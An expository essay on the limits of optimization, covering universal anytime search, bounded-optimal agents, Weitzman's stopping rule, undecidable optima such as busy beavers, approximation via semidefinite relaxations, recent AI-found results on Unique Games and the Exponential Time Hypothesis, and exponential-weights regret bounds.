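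This guarantee covers the whole performance profile. Let Q_p(t) be the best value that p reaches within t steps, including evaluation, and let Q_U(T) be the value of the universal optimizer's answer after T steps. Then, for every program p,

Q_U(T) ≥ Q_p(T / (4 · 2^(l(p)))).

For example, suppose a 20-bit program finds a 100 km route in a thousand steps and a 92 km route in a million. At a billion steps per second, the universal optimizer has a route of at most 100 km after about 4 seconds, and one of at most 92 km after about 70 minutes. The inequality holds for all programs at once. A crude program may have the best route in the first second and a more refined one an hour later, but the optimizer stays within the stated factor of both, so nobody has to choose between them. It also doesn't need Hutter's proofs of correctness, because a program that prints a poor route only wastes the time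 it uses.

This is performance universality, with a stated loss of time, on every problem whose candidates a computer can evaluate. How that loss affects quality depends on the shape of the rival's profile. Suppose a rival shortens its route by 1 km whenever its running time doubles. A factor of 4 · 2^20 is 22 doublings, so the universal optimizer's route is at most 22 km longer than that of a 20-bit rival with the same running time. Against a 1,000-bit rival, the route could be up to 1,002 km longer, which makes the guarantee useless for any real delivery round. If the rival's profile is a single step, even a small delay can leave the universal optimizer without a comparable answer at the deadline.

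Ray Solomonoff used the term *time-limited optimization* for problems in which the solver has a fixed time T to find the string that a given machine scores highest. One of his examples is designing, within six months, the cheapest car that meets certain specifications. He pointed out that Levin's procedure applies to these problems too. Since T is known, the optimizer can run each program p once, for 2^(−l(p)) · T steps. These times add up to at most T, and the result is at least as good as p's if T is at least 2^(l(p)) · (t + e). Knowing the deadline removes the factor of 4, but not the much larger factor that comes from searching through all programs.

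Another approach treats optimization as a series of search problems, where each problem is to find an answer better than the current best. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the example of finding ever shorter paths through a maze. The solver can reuse programs that solved earlier problems, which saves time if a better path requires only a small change to an earlier program.

### The best program for a given machine

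The universal optimizer's slowdown is different for each rival. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian set a stricter standard that penalizes delay and compares a program with all its rivals at once. They were dissatisfied with theories that call a chess program rational if it would eventually find the right move, even if that took 10^50 times too long. They call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run achieves a higher expected value in its environment. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must meet this standard, although it may be extremely hard to find.

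In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds. The third rule gives the best answer but has only a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. Running the first rule and then the second is worth 0.25, and no other sequence does better. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule, with no extra computing power.

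Exact bounded optimality may be too strict for general results, so they also define a looser version. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a fixed number k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, its worst-case performance on a machine k times faster is at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because a late answer may be worth less.

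Russell and Subramanian then use the doubling schedule to build one program that meets this looser standard whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing, then runs the first rule twice, then the third. On a machine four times faster, the answer worth 0.2 is ready after half a second and the one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best sequence takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, k is four times the largest speed-up required for any of them.

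This construction requires somebody to supply a good program for each deadline. The universal anytime optimizer finds its own programs, but the speed-up k it needs doubles with every extra bit in the rival's code. If programs can be any length, this guarantee gives no single k that covers them all. Russell and Subramanian use a computer with 8 megabytes of memory as an example for chess. A program on that computer has at most about 67 million bits, so the guarantee gives a k of about 2^(67 million), and they say they would not be satisfied with an enormous k.

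### When further search is worth its cost

Russell and Subramanian's universal program also needs outside information to determine when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can return its answer when the signal comes. But if the answer loses value with every second of delay, somebody has to set the quality at which the program stops, and the right level depends on how quickly the value falls. The universal anytime optimizer has the same problem, because it may already have found the best route but in general cannot determine that it has.

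The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version of the stopping problem. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines that Pandora has several closed boxes. Each contains a prize of unknown value, and she knows the probabilities of its possible values and the fee for opening it. She can open as many boxes as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best prize. If prizes arrive immediately, each box has a *reservation price* z, the solution of

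fee = expected value of max(prize − z, 0).

If Pandora already has a prize worth exactly a box's reservation price, z, the expected improvement from opening that box equals its fee. Weitzman proved that she should next open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best prize is worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed.

Suppose a dispatcher can try two optimizers, each costing $6 in delay to run. Optimizer A has a 50% chance of saving $40, and optimizer B has a 10% chance of saving $200, so each has an expected gain of $14 after its cost. An optimizer's reservation price is the saving already in hand at which running it would only break even. A's is $28, since a 50% chance of saving another $12 is worth $6, and B's is $140. The dispatcher should therefore run B first, and then A only if B fails. This plan is worth $26.60 on average, compared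 with $26.00 for the best plan that begins with A. Running B first is better because its success makes running A unnecessary.

The best option to try first can change if there is time for only one attempt. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies. The first is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a higher expected benefit, but the second has a small chance of a very large benefit. If the company can develop both, it should start with the second, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first. If it can develop only one, it should choose the first, which is worth 55.5 by itself, compared with 19.7 for the second.

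Weitzman's rule also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and that Pandora can't stop halfway through opening a box. Neither assumption is realistic for optimizers, because if one optimizer fails on a map, similar ones will probably fail too, and an anytime algorithm shows partial results as it runs. Weitzman warned that the rule does not easily extend to such cases. Still, any good stopping rule has to weigh the time further search would take against its likely benefit.

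The universal optimizer's guarantee provides very little information about that benefit. Suppose its best route after an hour, at a billion steps per second, is 94 km long. Then no 20-bit program can find and evaluate a shorter route within about 858,000 steps, because the optimizer would already have found it. A slower or longer program might still produce an 80 km route a second later. The guarantee gives no probability for this, and without one the dispatcher cannot calculate a reservation price for another hour of search. The universal distribution would in principle provide that probability, but no program can compute the distribution exactly.

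In practice, the probabilities have to come from experience with similar problems. A dispatcher who plans similar rounds every day can record how much each extra minute of search shortens the route, and how much this varies from day to day. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a method for deciding during a run whether to continue. The method accounts for variation in the algorithm's performance, changes in an answer's value over time, the difficulty of judging how good the current answer is, and the overhead of checking.

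## Which optima can no program find, however long it runs?

With unlimited time, a dispatcher could be certain of the shortest route, because an exhaustive search would eventually measure every route. Other problems have a best answer that no program can reliably identify, however long it runs, because of the halting problem.

### Halting as an optimization problem

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that reads the code of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would halt when given its own code. D then runs forever if p would halt, and halts if p would run forever. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it ran forever. That is impossible, so H cannot exist, and the halting problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers it correctly in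 every case.

Now take any program M, let the candidates be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the objective function be

f(n) = 1 if M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

A computer can find f(n) for any n by running M for n steps. A maximizer (a candidate with the highest value) always exists. If M halts after 5,000 steps, every number from 5,000 up is a maximizer, and if M never halts, every candidate is a maximizer because they all have the value 0.

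Suppose a solver returned a maximizer n for every M. We could then run M for n steps. If M halts in that time, we know that it halts. If it doesn't, f(n) is 0, and since n is a maximizer, no candidate has the value 1, so M never halts. The solver would therefore decide the halting problem, which no program can do. Accepting slightly worse answers doesn't help, because f only takes the values 0 and 1, so any answer whose value is within 0.9 of the maximum is a maximizer.

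The same difficulty can arise with only two candidates. Let A be worth 1/2, and let B be worth 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program that could always pick the better candidate could decide whether M halts. In this version B's value isn't computable, but a computer can approach it from below by starting at 0 and moving to 1 if M halts. *The Noncomputability of Immune Reaction Complexity* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which only two candidates can be the best and the loss of one depends on whether a program halts.

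For any single M, some program gives the right answer, since a program can just print that number, such as 5,000. The proof shows that no single program is right for every M.

### Reaching the best answer without recognizing it

An optimizer that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the best candidate so far, always finds a maximizer for this problem. If M halts after 5,000 steps, the optimizer has a maximizer once it reaches 5,000, and it can report this because no value exceeds 1. If M never halts, the first candidate is a maximizer, but the optimizer can never report this, because the values it has tried never rule out that M halts later.

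If a computer can list the candidates and evaluate each one, and a best candidate exists, this kind of search finds a best candidate after finitely many evaluations and never replaces it with a worse one. The universal anytime optimizer also finds one, since some program prints it. But no program can calculate, for every problem, how long to wait. If one could, a solver could wait that long, return its current candidate, and so solve the halting problem.

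### Busy beavers

In 1962 Tibor Radó posed the optimization problem of finding which Turing machine with n states and two symbols runs longest before halting, when started on a tape of zeros. Machines that never halt don't count. S(n) is the number of steps the longest-running machine takes.

If a program could compute S(n) for every n, it could decide whether any n-state machine halts. It would run the machine for S(n) steps, and a machine still running after that will never stop. Any number larger than S(n) would also work, so no computable function can stay above S.

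There are about 17 trillion five-state machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that runs for that many steps in 1989. A year later Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the longest-running machine that halts. The proof came in 2024, 35 years after the machine was found.

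Blanchard and colleagues reduced the 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789 by skipping redundant ones. Running a machine can show that it halts, but showing that it never halts requires an argument. Most of their arguments use a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halting situation, and has no way out under the machine's rules. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, and one of these machines settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A program called Coq checked the whole proof.

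The six-state problem is much harder. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page maintained by the online group behind the five-state proof, a contributor known as mxdys found a machine in June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. The notation 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The 2022 record was a tower of about 16 tens. In the new bound, the number of tens is itself a tower, and the number of tens in that second tower is a tower of about eight tens.

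On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines once. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on what happens when a simple arithmetic rule is repeated indefinitely, and mathematicians generally find such questions very difficult.

Larger machines can represent famous mathematical questions. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running this machine for that many steps.

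A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so it cannot prove the value of S(748). bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 493-state machine that runs forever, though a stronger set of axioms can't prove that it does. So a solver that relies on proofs, like Hutter's, will leave some optima unconfirmed, whichever consistent axioms it uses.

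### Compression, equations and plans

The shortest program for a string is another optimum that no program can always find. Suppose a program C could find it for every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, use C on each, and print the first one whose shortest program has more than a million bits. If C has 100,000 bits, this new program has only a few more, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If C is longer, raising the million-bit threshold gives the same contradiction.

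Polynomials provide examples with much simpler objective functions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no program can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in integers (whole numbers, including negative ones). *Undecidability and hardness in mixed-integer nonlinear programming* (Liberti, 2018) explains that minimizing polynomials over the integers is therefore undecidable too, because the equation p(x) = 0 has an integer solution if and only if the minimum of p(x)² is 0.

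A search through small integers for the minimum of (x³ + y³ + z³ − 42)² soon reaches 1, because 27 + 8 + 8 = 43. Only 0 would be lower, and for a long time nobody knew whether any three integers gave that value. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three that do, each with 17 digits.

Jeroslow (1973), in *There Cannot be any Algorithm for Integer Programming with Quadratic Constraints*, proved that no program can find the best value for all problems in which the unknowns are integers and the constraints may contain squares. The proof adds an unknown z that cannot be negative and asks for the smallest z that satisfies

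(1 − z) · p(x) = 0.

If p(x) = 0 has a solution, z can be 0, and otherwise it must be 1. Adding unknowns then turns the higher powers in p into products of two unknowns, and the identity uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2 turns those products into squares.

A single polynomial can act as a universal computer. Liberti describes one of degree 4 with 58 unknowns, published by James Jones in 1982. Two further numbers encode a program and its input, and the polynomial can equal 0 if and only if the program accepts that input. The difficulty comes from requiring the unknowns to be whole numbers. If they may be any real numbers, an algorithm by Alfred Tarski decides whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution. Allowing sine functions makes the problem undecidable again, because sin²(πx) is 0 only when x is an integer, so adding such terms to the objective restores the requirement.

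Planning is undecidable too if there is no deadline. One example is a robot that has no sensors and whose actions fail with known probabilities. A plan is a list of actions, and a program can calculate any plan's chance of reaching the goal. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no program can determine, for every problem of this type, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one above the threshold if it exists, but failing to find one, however long the program searches, doesn't prove that none exists.

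*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) extends the result to planners that receive partial information as they act and try to maximize their total reward over an unlimited future. Approximate planning becomes possible if later rewards count for less. Suppose no reward exceeds 1 and each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. The rewards after step 1,000 then add up to less than 0.005, so the planner can ignore them and still come close to the best total. Agents that must also learn how their environment works face further limits of this kind.

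### Computing the best value but not the best point

When the unknowns are continuous, a program may be able to calculate the best value but not the point that achieves it. Lee and colleagues proved this for several standard problems. They assume that the data are real numbers, which the program can read to any accuracy, but it must answer after reading finitely many digits.

Their simplest example is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints contain no powers or products of the unknowns. The task is to make x as large as possible, subject to x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and x + εy ≤ 1, where ε is a given number between −1 and 1. If ε is positive, the best choice is y = 0, which gives x = 1. If ε is negative, the best choice is y = 1, which gives x = 1 − ε, more than 1. If ε is 0, every y is equally good.

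The best value is the larger of 1 and 1 − ε, which a program can calculate as accurately as anyone wants. But the best y jumps from 1 to 0 as ε passes through 0. Suppose the solver has read a hundred digits of ε and all of them are 0. ε could still be slightly positive, slightly negative or exactly 0. If it is exactly 0, the zeros never end, so the solver has to choose a y while both signs are still possible. Any y it chooses is at least 1/2 away from at least one of 0 and 1, so its answer could be wrong by at least that much.

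Lee and colleagues derive the result from the halting problem. Let ε be 2^(−s) if a program M halts after s steps, and 0 if M never halts. A computer can calculate ε to any accuracy, because if M is still running after 100 steps, ε is within 2^(−100) of 0. Suppose a solver always got y right to within 0.4, and always gave the same answer for the same number. We could give it ε and then −ε. If M halts, one answer must be at most 0.4 and the other at least 0.6. If M never halts, both numbers are 0, so the answers are the same. We could then tell whether M halts by comparing the answers.

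The argument works, with some technical conditions, whenever a gradual change in the data makes the best point jump. If the jump has size κ, no program can always locate the best point to within less than κ/2. Lee and colleagues found such jumps in five other problems:

- dividing money among shares
- choosing the best mix of signals for a noisy communication channel
- finding the function that best distinguishes two probability distributions
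- finding short vectors in a lattice, a problem that matters in cryptography
- training a small neural network

For example, suppose one share always returns α times as much as another. The investor should put everything into the first share if α is above 1 and into the second if α is below 1. When α is very close to 1, a program may be unable to tell whether it is above or below 1, but the wrong choice then costs the investor almost nothing. Similarly, if ε is −10^(−9) in the linear program, choosing y = 0 gives x = 1 instead of 1.000000001.

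So the result matters much less to anyone who only wants a good value. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the minimum value of a computable continuous function on a box is always computable. A program can evaluate the function on a grid so fine that the values hardly change between neighbouring points. The lowest value on the grid is then within any chosen tolerance of the minimum, although the grid point that gives it may be far from any point where the function reaches its minimum. Some of these functions reach their minimum only at points whose coordinates no program can compute. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) makes the same distinction between the optimal value and the point that gives it, for data compression with a limited loss of quality.

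The location of the best point matters if people want to use the point itself. Lee and colleagues studied a neural network with three inputs and three hidden neurons, using at least 14 training examples. They constructed pairs of almost identical data sets. Apart from the order of the neurons, the weights that fit one data set perfectly are the negatives of the weights that fit the other. The two networks still give almost the same outputs. The theorem is therefore a warning to researchers who draw conclusions from individual weights, but it doesn't show that training produces networks that behave badly. Lee and colleagues proved it only for this small network, though they expect similar results for larger ones.

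They also point out that this affects methods that improve an answer step by step. The standard ones for the share and channel problems are known to converge on a best point, but no program can determine in every case when the current point is close to it, even where one can determine that the current *value* is close to the best.

Lee and colleagues suggest that other types of computer, including quantum computers, might get around these limits. Quantum computers wouldn't, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though more slowly. Restricting the data is more effective. If the coefficients of a linear program are fractions, a solver can check the sign of ε exactly, and algorithms that find a best point in polynomial time have existed since 1979.

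### Finite problems and their cost

Practical problems usually have finitely many candidate solutions, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, plans have deadlines, and a van has finitely many routes. If a program can evaluate each candidate, exhaustive search finds the best one and can confirm that it is the best. Jeroslow noted that integer programs become decidable once every unknown has an upper and a lower limit. Delivery routes are therefore hard to plan for reasons other than undecidability.

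But imposing a limit can change the answer. If x, y and z must be integers between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, the minimum of (x³ + y³ + z³ − 42)² is 1, although the minimum over all integers is 0. No program can calculate a large enough limit when given any polynomial, since a solver could then search up to that limit and decide whether the equation has an integer solution.

Large limits also make exhaustive search hopeless. If each of the 58 unknowns in Jones's polynomial can take 1,000 values, there are 10^174 combinations. For some finite problems, no general method is much faster than brute force. Stockmeyer's example is the problem of recognizing which programs do not accept their own code within 2^n steps, where n is the length of the code in bits. Any program that solves this problem must take more than 2^n steps on some of those programs. For a code of 1,000 bits, 2^n is about 10^301.

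This limit, like undecidability, applies to methods that must work on every problem of some type. Individual problems often have structure that makes them much easier. There are nearly 10^52 ways to choose three integers of up to 17 digits, and Booker and Sutherland found their solution by using number theory to skip almost all of them.

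## Can one method be best for a limited class of problems or against a limited set of rivals?

If all the problems an optimizer will face share some structure, one method can be provably best for them. Suppose an engineer has ten tests to find the blade angle, between 0° and 90°, that causes the least drag, and knows that drag falls steadily up to the best angle and rises steadily beyond it. After two tests, the engineer can rule out every angle on the side of the worse one that faces away from the better one. In 1953 the statistician Jack Kiefer worked out where to place each test so that ten tests narrow the range to about 1/89 of its width, or 1°. Kiefer also proved that no other black-box method can guarantee a narrower range. Ten evenly spaced tests can leave a range of 16°.

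Few practical problems are this simple. Much larger classes also have something like a universal method, but the guarantees are weaker.

### One solver for every problem in NP

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast solver for SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false settings that satisfy all of a formula's conditions, could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

The proof turns a problem's verifier into a formula. Suppose the verifier is a Turing machine that takes at most T steps. The formula has a variable for every statement such as "after 40 steps, square 12 contains a 1" or "after 40 steps, the machine is in state 3". It requires the tape to start with the problem written on it, but leaves the squares for the proposed answer free. It also requires each step to follow the machine's rules and the machine to accept at the end. Any values of the variables that satisfy the formula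 therefore contain an acceptable answer, along with a record of the verifier accepting it. The machine can reach only about T squares in T steps, so the number of variables is roughly proportional to T².

Programmers usually write a more direct translation. For a delivery round with twenty customers, 400 variables can represent statements such as "customer 7 is the third stop". Some conditions give each customer exactly one place in the order, and others keep the total distance within a limit. If the solver also reports when no settings meet the conditions, the dispatcher can find the shortest route by starting with a limit in the middle of the possible range and halving the range after each answer. If distances are in whole metres and the shortest route is under 1,048 km, twenty runs are enough to find its exact length.

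A universal computer can search for a good answer only if somebody supplies an optimizer, whereas a SAT solver needs only a description of what counts as a good answer. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a solver for any NP-complete problem could be used in place of a SAT solver. According to *Computational Complexity*, tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including colouring a map with three colours and finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends.

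This universality extends to performance only if P = NP. In that case one solver handles all these problems in polynomial time, and otherwise no solver does. Even a polynomial-time solver might be slow, because translating a problem into a formula can make it longer. If a problem of length n becomes a formula of length n², and the number of steps the solver takes is the cube of the formula's length, it takes n⁶ steps, or 10^18 for n = 1,000.

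In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that settling whether P = NP, which was still open in early December 2026, will need techniques that AI will not find on its own. He also asks what a proof that P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. Many NP-complete problems that arise in practice are not hard cases. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that existing tools often solve them or come close to the best answer, and that a proof of NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up.

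### Settling for a nearly best answer

Translating a problem into SAT preserves perfect answers but not nearly perfect ones. For example, settings that satisfy all but one of the conditions for a delivery round may put two customers in the same place in the order, which isn't a valid route. Approximation therefore needs its own theory, and the most complete part concerns *constraint satisfaction problems*.

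One of the simplest is Max Cut. Suppose a dispatcher has two vans and a list of pairs of parcels that should travel separately, and wants to separate as many pairs as possible. With three parcels and all three pairs on the list, two parcels must share a van, so at most two pairs can be separated. Finding the best division is NP-hard in general, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

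A constraint satisfaction problem has variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, such as "van 1" and "van 2". Each constraint involves only a few variables and comes from a fixed list of types. Max Cut has only one type, which requires two variables to differ. Other examples are MaxSAT with at most three variables per constraint and colouring a map so that as many neighbouring countries as possible have different colours.

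Tossing a coin for each parcel separates half of the pairs on average, which is at least 0.5 times the best possible number. For decades nobody knew a fast method with a much better guarantee. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found one that guarantees 0.878 times the best possible number.

Their method starts by writing van 1 as +1 and van 2 as −1. If x and y are the numbers for two parcels, (1 − xy)/2 is 1 when the parcels are in different vans and 0 when they are in the same one. Maximizing the sum of these scores over all listed pairs is the Max Cut problem. Goemans and Williamson then replaced each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction, in a space with as many dimensions as there are parcels. The cosine of the angle between two arrows replaces xy. This new problem, called a *semidefinite relaxation*, is easier than the original because an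 algorithm can come as close as we like to its best score in polynomial time. Its best score is also at least as high as the original problem's, because two opposite arrows can still represent +1 and −1.

The arrows don't yet assign parcels to vans, so the method divides the space in two with a random flat cut through the arrows' common starting point. Parcels whose arrows are on one side go in van 1, and the others go in van 2. The probability that two arrows end up on different sides is the angle between them divided by 180°.

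| Angle between two arrows | Relaxed score for the pair | Probability of separation | Probability ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 134° | 0.847 | 0.744 | 0.879 |
| 150° | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column is at least 0.878 at every angle. The expected number of separated pairs is therefore at least 0.878 times the relaxed score, and so at least 0.878 times the best possible number. With three parcels that should all travel separately, the best arrows are 120° apart. The relaxed score is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, while the random cut separates two pairs, the maximum possible.

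### One best method for every constraint problem

In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra proved that a relaxation of this type is the best method for every constraint satisfaction problem, if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Each type of problem has a worst-case ratio between the true best score and the relaxed one. One general procedure comes as close to this ratio as the user wants in polynomial time, and under the two assumptions no polynomial-time method can guarantee anything better.

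The procedure doesn't need a special way of turning arrows into answers for each type of problem. One version, which Raghavendra published with David Steurer, merges variables whose arrows point in nearly the same direction. The number of variables left depends on the accuracy the user wants, but not on the size of the original problem, so exhaustive search can handle them. For any fixed accuracy, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it grows extremely quickly as the user demands more accuracy.

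Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, every point in a network gets one of a fixed set of colours, and every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. For example, a rule might require the second colour to be three places further round a colour wheel. If some colouring obeys all the rules, finding one is easy, because choosing a colour for one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from games in which no colouring obeys more than 1%, and that the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes this as a problem that is hard even if you are willing to accept a poor approximation.

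Suppose the relaxation gives some small parcel problem a score well above the true maximum. Raghavendra's proof uses that problem as a building block for translating unique games into much larger parcel problems. Some of these have a true maximum near the inflated score, and others have one near the small problem's true maximum. A fast method that could always tell the two kinds apart would also solve the unique games. So if the conjecture is true, wherever the relaxation fails, every other fast method must fail by as much on some problems.

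In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, including a version that the proof checker Lean had verified. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the initial impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz noted that the proof relies on a completely new, recursively built code. OpenAI had also proved the main consequences, for Max Cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems, without using the conjecture, so Raghavendra's result now depends only on P ≠ NP.

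This is performance universality for a large and useful class, but only among polynomial-time methods, judged by how close they come to the best score in the worst case. Other methods can do better on particular problems. If the parcels and listed pairs form a network that can be drawn on paper without any links crossing, a different polynomial-time algorithm finds the best division exactly. Slower methods, such as exhaustive search, can also do better if they are allowed more than polynomial time.

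The universal method can also have the best worst-case guarantee and still guarantee no more than random settings achieve on average. If each condition in a MaxSAT problem involves exactly three different variables, random settings satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

Delivery routes are outside the class because a route that skips a customer is useless, however many other conditions it meets. By contrast, a dispatcher can accept a few incompatible parcels in the same van.

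### A faster algorithm for problems too large to store

An algorithm from October 2026 is an extreme case of how little a better growth rate can mean in practice.

The algorithm solves 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every setting of n variables takes up to 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one. Most use it to show that some other problem has no fast algorithm.

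On 16 October, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model needed 14 million output tokens (pieces of text) and no human input. The algorithm also counts how many settings satisfy the formula. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

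Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent falls below cn for any c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. Even if C were only 1, the algorithm would save almost nothing on a formula with a million variables. Older randomized algorithms already solve 3-SAT in about 2^(0.39n) steps.

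Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that, according to Anthropic's analysis, the company's algorithm beats brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Szeider calculated a similar limit for OpenAI's algorithm in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. That algorithm performs an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,456) variables and conditions.

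The solvers people use for SAT work differently. Most rely on conflict-driven clause learning, which tries settings until they contradict a condition, works out which choices caused the contradiction, and adds a condition that rules out that combination. These solvers often handle large industrial problems, but they take exponential time on some simple formulas, such as one stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Fortnow expects that no version of the new algorithm will beat these solvers in practice.

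Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, uses the refutation to criticize how computer scientists define efficiency. In 1965 Jack Edmonds chose the word "good" to describe what made his algorithm for pairing up the points of a network better than listing every possible pairing. Recht thinks complexity theorists have since become absorbed in puzzles about such definitions and lost sight of the problems that motivated them. That is a fair criticism of any claim that the new algorithm is a better way to solve SAT. But growth rates are useful when the constants are modest, as they often are, and Edmonds's algorithm is an example.

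The refutation doesn't decide whether P = NP, because the new running time is still much more than polynomial. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved the algebraic analogue.

### Competing with a fixed set of rivals

We can also limit the rivals instead of the problems. Suppose a dispatcher owns 1,000 route planners and has to choose one for each of 10,000 delivery rounds. After each round, traffic records show how well every planner's route would have done, measured as a loss between 0 and 1. The dispatcher knows nothing about future traffic, which needn't follow any pattern.

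A rule without randomness can fail badly here. With just two planners, the traffic might give a loss of 1 to whichever planner the rule chooses each time and 0 to the other. The rule would then lose 10,000 in total, while the better planner would lose at most 5,000.

The *exponential-weights* method avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on past results. Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed methods of this kind around 1990. Every planner starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the dispatcher picks a planner with a probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies every planner's weight by e^(−η · loss). The learning rate η determines how quickly the method reacts. With η = 0.074, a planner whose total loss is 50 higher than another's has about a fortieth of the other's weight.

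*Regret* is the difference between the method's total loss and that of the best single rival, judged in hindsight. For N rivals and T rounds, with the best choice of η, the expected regret is at most

√((T/2) · ln N).

For 1,000 planners and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, W. It starts at N and can never be less than the best planner's own weight, which ends at e^(−η · L*), where L* is that planner's total loss. Each round multiplies W by at most e^(−η · ℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the method's expected loss in that round. The −η · ℓ appears because W shrinks more when heavily weighted planners do badly, and η²/8 is the most that differences between the planners can offset. If L is the method's expected total loss, putting these facts together gives

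e^(−η · L*) ≤ N · e^(−η · L + T · η²/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + η · T/8. The method is slow to abandon bad planners when η is small and reacts too strongly to chance results when η is large. Setting η = √(8 · ln N / T) makes the last two terms equal and gives the bound.

No other method can do much better. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each planner's loss in each round is 0 or 1. Any method of choosing among them then has an expected total loss of 5,000. But the luckiest of 1,000 planners will typically lose only about 4,840, so any method has an expected regret of about 160.

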